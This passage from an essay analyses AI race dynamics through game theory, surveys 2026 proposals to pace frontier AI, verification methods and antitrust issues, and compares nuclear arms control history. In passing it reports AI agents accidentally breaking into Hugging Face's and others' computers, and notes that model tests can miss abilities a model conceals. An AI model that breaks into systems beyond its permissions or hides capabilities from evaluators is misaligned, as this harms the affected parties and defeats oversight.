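| | B is careful | B rushes |
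|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A now does better by being careful if B is careful, but still does better by rushing if B rushes. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one in which both developers are careful and one in which both rush.

Let p be the probability A assigns to B being careful. Care is worth 4p to A on average, and rushing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 + p. Care is at least as good as rushing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3. If A thinks there is only a 60% chance that B will be careful, care is worth 2.4 and rushing 2.6, so A rushes even though it would most like both to be careful. B may make the same calculation, in which case both rush and each feels it was right not to trust the other.

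Promises are of limited help, because a developer will promise to be careful whether it means to be careful or to rush. One that means to rush gets 3 instead of 2 if its rival believes the promise. Developers therefore need some other reason to trust each other, or a way to check that their rivals are being careful.

More rivals make this harder. Suppose there are five developers, and being careful is worthwhile for each only if all the others are careful too. If a developer thinks each of its four rivals has an independent 90% chance of being careful, it can be only about 66% sure that all four will be, which is just under the two-thirds it needs.

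### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, worked out what makes cooperation easier in games like this. All three were at OpenAI at the time. If a is the payoff for mutual care, b for being careful alone, c for rushing alone and d for mutual rushing, it is rational to cooperate when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

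Five conditions follow from the inequality. In the table above, a one-point change in any of the four payoffs lowers the confidence a developer needs from 67% to 50%. (The effects are equal only because of the numbers chosen.)

- **High trust:** Each developer thinks the other will probably cooperate, so p is high.
- **Shared upside:** Mutual care is worth a lot. In the example, a rises from 4 to 5.
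- **Low exposure:** A developer that is careful alone loses little. Here b rises from 0 to 1.
- **Low advantage:** A developer that rushes alone gains little. Here c falls from 3 to 2.
- **Shared downside:** Mutual rushing is bad for both. Here d falls from 2 to 1.

Fear of a disaster lowers c and d, which favours cooperation. But if one company's disaster would hurt everyone, the fear also lowers b, because a careful developer would still suffer from its rival's mistake. If b falls from 0 to −1 and nothing else changes, the confidence a developer needs rises from 67% to 75%. A shared fear can therefore make cooperation more or less likely. It helps most when each developer mainly fears its own system, and least when each mainly fears the others'.

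Companies could cooperate in this sense by keeping to a common safety standard while still competing on price, speed and features. Askell and colleagues also expect cooperation to be easier over many rounds than in a single one, since a company that cuts corners can lose its rivals' cooperation in later rounds. Very rapid progress would weaken this effect by leaving fewer rounds in which to retaliate. Amodei named the fast progress in 2026 as one of his two reasons for slowing down.

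Their model treats care as all or nothing, which they acknowledge is too simple. Companies can invest a little or a lot in safety, and one may fall short without intending to. If an agreement doesn't say clearly what counts as cheating, each side may believe that only it has kept its word.

### Promises to share the prize

Some proposals would give rivals a common goal by changing what happens after one of them wins. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a common good principle, which holds that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. A developer that believed its rivals would follow this principle would lose less by coming second, which would lower both its enmity and its exposure. But nearly every AI company already claims to work for humanity, so rivals can learn little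 about what a company will do from its endorsement of the principle.

The Windfall Clause is a more concrete proposal, which Bostrom sketched in the same book and Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues developed in a 2020 report. A company that signs it commits to giving away part of its profits if they ever reach an enormous level, such as 1% of the world's economic output. Signing costs almost nothing now because no company earns nearly that much.

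The clause changes the game only modestly. In the original dilemma, rushing alone pays 5 and mutual care pays 4. Suppose the clause applies to anything a developer earns above 4. Even if it took the whole excess, rushing alone would still pay 4, the same as mutual care. A stricter clause would also take money from careful developers, because it penalises high earnings whether or not the company was careless.

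Giving the money to the losing rival would work better, because it makes losing less painful as well as making winning less attractive. If a developer that rushes alone has to give 1.5 of its 5 points to its careful rival, the two end up with 3.5 and 1.5. Care is then the better choice for any developer that is more than 50% confident its rival will also be careful. With a transfer of 2 points, care is never worse than rushing. But competitors that agree to share their profits look a lot like a cartel, and a company rich enough to owe a windfall might also be powerful enough to avoid paying it.

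OpenAI went further in its 2018 Charter. It promised to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A rival that believed this promise would have much less reason to rush near the end of the race, when a close competitor seems most dangerous, judging by Armstrong and colleagues' model.

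OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is close enough, safe enough and has the right values, so no outsider can show that it has broken the promise. The promise may still formally apply, but it had no visible effect in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic competed hard for the lead. Altman and Brockman did not mention the promise in their statement of 30 November. They wrote that AI developers must keep competing commercially and nationally while working together on common standards.

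### Employees ask for brakes

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the companies could be close to automating AI research, after which progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing all frontier AI development if necessary.

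The signatories promised nothing themselves, so there was nothing to check. But John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a good reason for signing anyway. He said the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. This matters in an assurance game because a developer that privately wants to be careful will still rush if it thinks its rivals are unaware of the danger.

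The list included people who can influence their companies' plans, among them Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. It did not show that any of them would act first. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

### Amodei's three steps and his rivals' replies

Amodei took up the employees' phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his essay of 12 September. He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying their misbehaviour. By 2026 they were capable enough to study and dangerous enough to need it. Amodei believed that even an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He proposed three steps:

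- **Embedded evaluators:** Outside experts work inside each frontier developer, with access like an employee's, and report on its safety practices.
- **Democratic coordination:** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
- **Global coordination:** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

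Anthropic committed only to the first step, which was a sensible place to begin because rivals would need evaluators to check any promise they made at the second. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei expected them to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to.

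Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed an hour and a half later, and Demis Hassabis said that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Only Altman made a promise that anyone could later check, which was that OpenAI would let in evaluators too.

Musk soon added a qualification. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported his view that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could choose not to release what they developed. He and Amodei had endorsed the same slogan but had not agreed on what should slow down. Withholding a model protects the public from people who would misuse it, but the company can still use that model to build the next one, and Amodei's first concern was AI that speeds up AI research.

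By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI had let evaluators in, though with less access than they had promised. The evaluators also need to be independent of the companies they inspect. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reported that Anthropic would pay one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. This arrangement has the same weakness as financial auditing, where companies normally pay their own auditors and an auditor who upsets a client may lose it. Paying evaluators from a fund to which every developer contributed would reduce this problem.

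### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal safety controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump would name somebody to oversee the accord.

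An external auditor can check whether a company has the controls it claims. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that fails an audit or leaves faces no legal penalty. The accord still builds some trust, because six competitors have publicly accepted similar inspections, and a company that refused one would attract attention. It does much less to reduce the reward for rushing, because it sets no limit on speed. Trump had also rejected a slowdown earlier that month, so the companies had little reason to fear that the government would punish them for moving fast.

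There were still no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, according to an Axios article republished by the news site Ya Libnan. This fairly describes what the government did, but it leaves out individual companies' voluntary pauses.

### Washington and Beijing

Amodei thinks the size of the American lead over China limits how far American companies can slow down by themselves. If Chinese developers were nine months behind, American ones could spend up to nine months on extra safety work and still be level. Berkowitz quotes Amodei's warning that a longer delay would let projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party pull ahead. In Askell and colleagues' terms, a lead lowers exposure. Mowshowitz believes the lead is larger than Amodei assumes, which would give American companies more time for safety work.

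To protect the lead, Amodei supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, better defences against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. These policies make it safer for the United States to hold back, but they probably make China less likely to do so. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude the country from AI governance. If a government thinks an offer of cooperation is a trick, it will not put the chance of cooperation at two-thirds.

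ABC News reported that Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty. He thinks a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Agreeing to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. The hardest would be a speed limit on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves. He compared such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

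The ranking makes sense in game-theoretic terms. A state gains little from letting strangers make biological weapons with its models, so it would want a ban even if it doubted that its rival would comply. A speed limit would require both states to give up something valuable, and each would want to know that the other had complied. The missile comparison also has a weak point, because spy satellites can photograph missile silos but not the methods a laboratory uses to improve a model.

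The United States and China took a small first step when President Xi visited Washington in September. Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that they would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold further talks, the next by November. The United States called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement used the plainer "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

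Neither government promised to slow down or to let the other inspect anything. Each also decides which incidents to report, so silence on the channel could mean that nothing has happened or that one of them is hiding an incident. But the channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into Chinese computers by accident, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a quick explanation might persuade Beijing that the break-in was not an attack.

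### A law or a limit

On 30 November Amodei and OpenAI's leaders published new proposals within hours of each other. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned from voluntary steps to legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists the five things he wants Congress to require:

- risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally
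- independent testing, with government power to block models it considers unsafe
- independent evaluators embedded in each company
- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a powerful new model to develop its successor
- safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance further

A law would apply to companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement. It would also reduce the need for trust, because a developer would no longer have to guess whether its rivals would be careful voluntarily. The waiting period is unusual in limiting speed directly. A 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations of models a year, and a 60-day wait to about six. The wait wouldn't limit how much each generation could improve, so the safety thresholds would have to do that.

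Anthropic's private lobbying also indicates what it would accept. A draft bill it had shared with a few congressional offices leaked in the autumn. The draft would have let the Commerce Department, backed by an independent evaluator's assessment, ask a federal court to block a dangerous model with insufficient safeguards. It would also have overridden some state laws, and Zvi Mowshowitz thought the federal standard offered in return was far too weak. His *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, who said that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted and that some ideas about pacing were still too new to put into a bill. By November Amodei was arguing that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas.

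Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that careful companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. If Amodei's only worry is China, better verification could change his mind. If he thinks a pause would be a mistake even if everyone joined, he fears the same disaster as those who want one but does not fully share their goal. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, who want to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, value caution more than he does.

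In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose a limit on how smart a superintelligence may become relative to people. The limit could rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They argue that alignment is not enough, because even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

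A limit on intelligence needs a measure of it. They favour perplexity, used alongside other tests, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a text has N words and the model gives them the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

For example, a model that gives four words the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

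Perplexity could be a useful shared metric because it takes little compute to measure and is hard to improve without making a better model. But two companies' numbers are comparable only if they use the same text, count words in the same way, and test models that haven't seen the text before. Later training can also make a model much better at tasks but slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity might then make a company near a threshold look safer than it is.

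OpenAI decided to publish its progress on perplexity, although it considers the numbers commercially sensitive. Outsiders cannot confirm the numbers without access to the models, but rivals can compare them with their own. Altman and Brockman also complained that they have to make safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, which is the problem players face in an assurance game.

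Altman and Brockman promised fewer specific rules than Amodei, and left open who would set and enforce the thresholds. Both proposals depend on governments or rivals adopting them. Other leaders gave general support on the same day or soon after. Hassabis endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was no way forward without regulation.

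### Safety rules or protection from competitors

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules of their own industry to suit themselves. His main argument is that audits and evaluators are fixed costs, which a company pays however much it sells. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 0.02% of revenue at a company earning $50 billion, but 10% at a start-up earning $100 million. Sacks adds that such rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

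He is right about the arithmetic if the rules cover every model. A law could avoid most of the problem by applying only to the most capable models, which cost so much to train that their developers can afford an audit. Exempting small models is risky, though, because people can download many of them and remove their safeguards.

A speed limit gives other companies time to catch up by holding back the leaders, who would otherwise be the first to use powerful new models to build better ones. But if everyone must move at the same pace, a company that is ahead can expect to stay there. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but objects that Amodei's company is currently winning the race and should not set its pace. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, likewise wrote that a small group of commercially aligned companies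 should not write the rules.

These are good reasons to have someone else draft the law, but the danger may still be real. A company can sincerely fear a disaster and also see that a law to prevent it would hurt competitors.

In September Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, their appeal was just a bid for regulatory capture. This test is unfair because, in the assurance game, a sincere developer that is only 60% confident in its rivals will decline to go first, and so will an insincere one. Going first would be better evidence of a developer's motives, so OpenAI's pause in September and Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next training run by at least six weeks are some evidence against Sacks's view. Neither is conclusive, because both companies also needed time to fix their own security.

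### When restraint looks like a cartel

An agreement to slow down could also be illegal. The Sherman Act, America's main antitrust law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. Laws that protect joint research, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, only partly cover pacing agreements.

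About a week later, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI development, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Companies can announce the same intention without making an agreement, so a court may dismiss the claim. But careful companies need to say openly what they will do if they are to trust one another, and every such statement may become evidence against them.

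Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was hostile to the request. According to the Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he believes companies that ask for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption want to keep competitors out. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said his company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no waiver to talk about it.

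Lehane and Amodei could both be right, because they may mean different things by safety cooperation. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 policy statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. If Anthropic finds that a certain kind of training makes agents attack other computers, it can probably warn OpenAI on similar grounds. The policy is much less reassuring for companies that want to agree on when to release a model or how fast to improve it.

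Several current and former officials think existing law is flexible enough. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, invited frontier developers to bring him specific concerns. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Companies can also ask the department whether it would object to a plan, but a favourable answer would not stop private plaintiffs like the four consumers from suing. The question was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether a coordinated slowdown deserves special protection.

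A law that sets the same speed limit for each company would largely avoid the problem, because competitors can obey a law without making a deal with one another. This is a practical reason to prefer Amodei's November proposals to a private pact, whatever his motives.

### What inspectors can and cannot see

Any of these agreements would work better if the parties could check on each other. In *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues reviewed ten ways to do this, including satellite images, inspections and monitoring built into chips. The methods differ widely in what they reveal.

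| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Satellite images and power records** | Large data centres and roughly how much electricity they use | What the chips are computing |
| **Chip sales records and location checks** | Where large numbers of new chips have gone | Smuggled chips and older stock |
| **Logs kept by the chips** | Large training runs that a developer did not declare | Work on chips outside the scheme |
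| **Embedded evaluators** | Staff who ignore the company's stated procedures | Projects the company keeps from them |
| **Tests of a finished model** | Dangerous abilities that the model displays | Models nobody submits and abilities a model conceals |
| **Whistleblowers** | Secret projects and false reports | Projects run by a few loyal people |

Yonadav Shavit proposed the most detailed scheme for using chips to monitor AI training in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. The developer would later have to show inspectors a training record that could have produced those snapshots. Inspectors could then detect a large hidden run without watching all of it. The scheme would need chips designed or updated for the purpose, and inspectors would need to know where nearly all of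 the world's advanced chips are.

All methods based on computing power also become less reliable as algorithms improve. If developers halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability every year, a limit that stops a dangerous model today will allow an equally capable one next year. The parties would have to keep agreeing to lower the limit.

The speed limit that Amodei wants would be especially hard to verify from outside. A data centre looks much the same whether a company is using its chips to answer customers' questions or to run AI agents that design the next model. An evaluator inside the company could tell the difference from the logs. American developers could therefore probably verify a domestic agreement fairly soon if they gave evaluators enough access. For an agreement between the United States and China, each country would have to admit the other's inspectors to its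 most secret laboratories or accept much weaker evidence.

Verification can be useful without being perfect. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a developer that rushes alone gets 5. If inspectors catch it early enough for its rival to start rushing too, both developers get 2. If the probability of this is v, rushing alone is worth 5 − 3v on average, and being careful alone is worth 2v. Mutual care becomes an equilibrium once v is above 1/3, because 5 − 3v is then less than 4, the payoff from mutual care. At v = 1/2, a developer needs to be 67% confident that its rival will be careful, as in the assurance game at the start. At v = 0.8, it needs to be only 22% confident.

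These figures assume that inspectors catch cheating quickly and never raise a false alarm. If a developer can gain a decisive lead in six weeks, an inspection every three months may find the evidence too late. If a monthly check wrongly accused a careful developer 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false accusation within a year would be 46%, and a rival that responded by rushing would destroy the agreement even though nobody had cheated. Askell and colleagues note that some forgiveness can stop such errors from starting a cycle of distrust. A party that suspects cheating should have to ask for an explanation, and perhaps a second inspection, before it abandons its own precautions.

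## What attempts to control nuclear and biological weapons suggest

Governments negotiated over nuclear and biological weapons long before anyone proposed limiting the speed of AI development. They too feared a disaster that would hurt everyone and doubted that their rivals would keep a promise. The results varied widely. The Baruch Plan of 1946 never took effect, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 until the country dissolved.

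### The plan to hand atomic energy to the United Nations

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. It was disbanding much of its army, and its leaders counted on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of western Europe. Many of them expected the American lead to last for years. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) repeats a joke from wartime Washington that the Russians couldn't deliver a bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase. The Soviet Union had just as much to gain by catching up, and Stalin had begun a crash programme in August 1945.

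Officially, the US and Soviet governments both wanted to keep atomic energy out of war. In December 1945, Stalin agreed that the United Nations should set up a commission on the subject. The following month, a committee appointed by the US Secretary of State asked five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, to work out what the United States should propose. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues' *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, after the two men who led the work.

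The consultants first considered, and unanimously rejected, the obvious plan, in which countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. Work on reactors and work on bombs are largely the same, so inspectors would have to watch all of it. A single plant for separating uranium would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists. The consultants doubted that first-rate experts would want such a dreary job. Less able inspectors would fail because they could not search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Suspicion would also give each country a reason to cheat before its neighbours did.

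The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. Countries could still operate safer reactors under licence. This would make inspection much simpler, because any uranium separation plant that did not belong to the Authority would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to establish what its owner intended. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would end up with all of them if the system collapsed.

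President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and changed their plan. He left mining to private companies and added punishments that violators could not veto in the Security Council. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate.

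Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan to ban the weapons first. Countries would destroy their bombs within three months and pass laws against violations within six, as the newspaper report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* described it. The plan kept the veto. In July Gromyko told a committee that only cooperation among nations, not inspection, could guarantee peace, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*.

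In December the commission voted ten to none to approve a report containing Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council. The United States and the Soviet Union had both carried on with their bomb programmes during the talks. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the number of bombs in the world grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

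### Why each side wanted the other to go first

Neither plan could take effect all at once, and each would have left the other side exposed if the deal had broken down early.

| | An early step | If the deal then collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| **Baruch's plan** | The Authority surveys the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's | The United States still has its bombs and knows more about the Soviet programme |
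| **Gromyko's plan** | The United States destroys its bombs | The Soviet Union still has its large army and a bomb programme that nobody has inspected |

Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, described the problem in a letter to Truman in July 1946. He wrote that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

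Smaller steps can reduce this problem. Suppose a country gains 4 from a completed deal but loses 8 if the other side walks away after the country's first step. If p is the probability it assigns to the other side completing the deal, the step is worth taking when 4p ≥ 8(1 − p), so p must be at least 2/3. If the two sides instead take four matched steps, the country risks losing only 2 at each step, and p needs to be only 1/3.

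But information is hard to give up in small, reversible steps. If inspections had given the United States a map of Soviet plants, its bomber crews would still have had the map if the talks then failed. Zaidi and Dafoe consider it a basic obstacle to arms control that monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side can reveal enough to endanger the other. The United States could more easily have given up its bombs in stages, but the size of its stockpile was secret, and a Soviet inspector could not have confirmed that a reported total was complete.

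The negotiators spent much of their time on the veto, which mattered less. If a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without the Security Council's approval. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the original report, criticised Baruch's insistence on the point for this reason.

### Whether the plan ever had a chance

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the talks faced so many obstacles that they would have failed even with better diplomacy. The United States and the Soviet Union were quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran. By the middle of 1946 the American government had given up hope of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda, and the Soviet government was doing much the same. The historian David Holloway reaches a similar view of Stalin in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. He quotes Gromyko, who said forty years later he was certain Stalin would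 not have given up building his own bomb.

Others see a missed opportunity. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, in its introduction to Acheson's letter accompanying the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, calls the report an opportunity to avoid a nuclear arms race and notes that Baruch then amended its terms. On this reading, the United States had a fairer plan and replaced it with one that the Soviet Union was bound to refuse. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, also faults the Americans for relying too heavily on their technical scheme and paying little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. The Soviet position was somewhat flexible too. Holloway's documents show that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, though within the Security Council system, where he had a veto.

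The pessimists have the better case about 1946. Baruch made the plan harsher, but the consultants' version had the same problem with the order of steps, since it set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. Holloway thinks Stalin showed interest in inspection mainly to look reasonable while his scientists worked on the bomb.

Negotiating earlier might have had better odds. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating before anyone had one. His advice had little effect. Nobody knows whether Stalin would have responded, but neither country would yet have had a weapon to give up. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race is often safest while the teams don't know where they stand. This suggests that AI developers and governments should agree on limits before one of them has a large lead.

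### What an Authority for AI would lack

According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), researchers tend to treat the Baruch Plan as a warning, though Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the idea of international control in a 2024 paper. An AI version might put the largest data centres under international ownership and license companies to do everything else.

The consultants' simplest test for cheating depended on uranium, the only material found in nature that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) similarly notes that nuclear energy involves well-defined techniques and specific materials found in only some parts of the world. The closest equivalent in AI is advanced chips, which are also hard to make. But companies already own millions of them and use them for ordinary business, so finding chips outside the Authority's control would not prove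 cheating unless governments had first brought all existing chips under that control.

AI's commercial value is an even larger difference. In 1946 nobody had a nuclear power industry to lose. An Authority for AI would have to take over the main business of companies with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, and their customers would object as well. More parties would also have to agree. Only the United States could offer to give up the bomb in 1946, but several private companies in at least two countries now build frontier AI.

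Zaidi and Dafoe add that the value of nuclear weapons levels off. A country that can retaliate after any attack gains little from building more, which makes a limit easier to accept. They see no obvious level at which more capable AI would stop being useful. If they are right, an AI treaty would require its members to give up more than the treaties that capped missiles did.

The consultants' argument about expertise applies to AI with little change. Inspectors who don't understand the latest training methods will overlook a dangerous project even if they have access to the building. An agency could keep up by doing its own research, as the Authority would have done, but it would then be one more organisation developing a dangerous technology.

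The 1946 report also relied on "denaturing" nuclear fuel, which meant adding an ingredient that would spoil it for bombs but not for power stations. Other scientists soon criticised the idea, and it did not work as hoped. Safeguards built into downloadable AI models have a similar weakness, because users can remove them. An agreement that relied on such safeguards could therefore fail even if every party complied with it.

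### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's smaller bargain

The next attempt was much less ambitious. In 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that gave up the idea of building weapons, as *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022) recounts. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote and inspect peaceful uses of the technology. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement of this kind may be far more feasible than giving one body a monopoly.

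By then more countries wanted the bomb, which could deter a stronger enemy and bring prestige. France tested one in 1960 and China in 1964. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union remained enemies, but both wanted to prevent the bomb from spreading, and Soviet leaders particularly feared a West German bomb. Many smaller countries were in an assurance game with their neighbours, in which each would rather go without the bomb if the others did too.

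The treaty opened for signature in 1968. It recognises five nuclear powers, the countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and rests on an exchange:

- **Everyone else** promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear material.
- **The five nuclear powers** promise not to help others get the bomb and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.
- **All members** may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and should help one another to do so.

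A member can leave with three months' notice.

Inspectors check the promise largely by bookkeeping. For each plant, they work out

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg, ships 60 kg and finishes with 89.5 kg, then 0.5 kg is missing. Inspectors weigh containers, take samples, and use seals and cameras to make sure nobody moves material between visits. The IAEA assumes that 8 kg of plutonium is enough for a bomb, so half a kilogram is not alarming. But at a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a measurement error of 1% is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, so inspectors cannot rely on this accounting alone at large plants.

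Checking a country's records also misses whatever the country doesn't declare. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and found its declared material in order, while Iraq worked on a secret bomb programme in other buildings there and elsewhere. They discovered how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional agreement that lets it visit more places and test for traces of undeclared work, and most members have since accepted the agreement.

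Detecting a violation does not end it. In 1992 the IAEA's samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran was breaking its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later bombed three Iranian nuclear sites.

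### Whether the treaty slowed the spread

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea is the only country to have left it. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory and joined too.

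This record does not prove that the treaty worked, because countries that didn't want the bomb had the least reason not to join. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this by using countries' records on other treaties to estimate how willing each was to make such commitments. They still found that members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Their method adjusts only for differences that show up in those records, so a country's private doubts about the bomb could still explain part of the result.

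American pressure also helps to explain the low number. South Korea and Taiwan both worked secretly towards a bomb in the 1970s, and the United States, which protected them, made them stop. Being a member of the treaty had not stopped Taiwan from trying, but the treaty probably made American pressure easier, because the United States could demand that its allies keep a promise they had made. The treaty also gave nervous neighbours regular evidence about one another, which is what players in an assurance game need.

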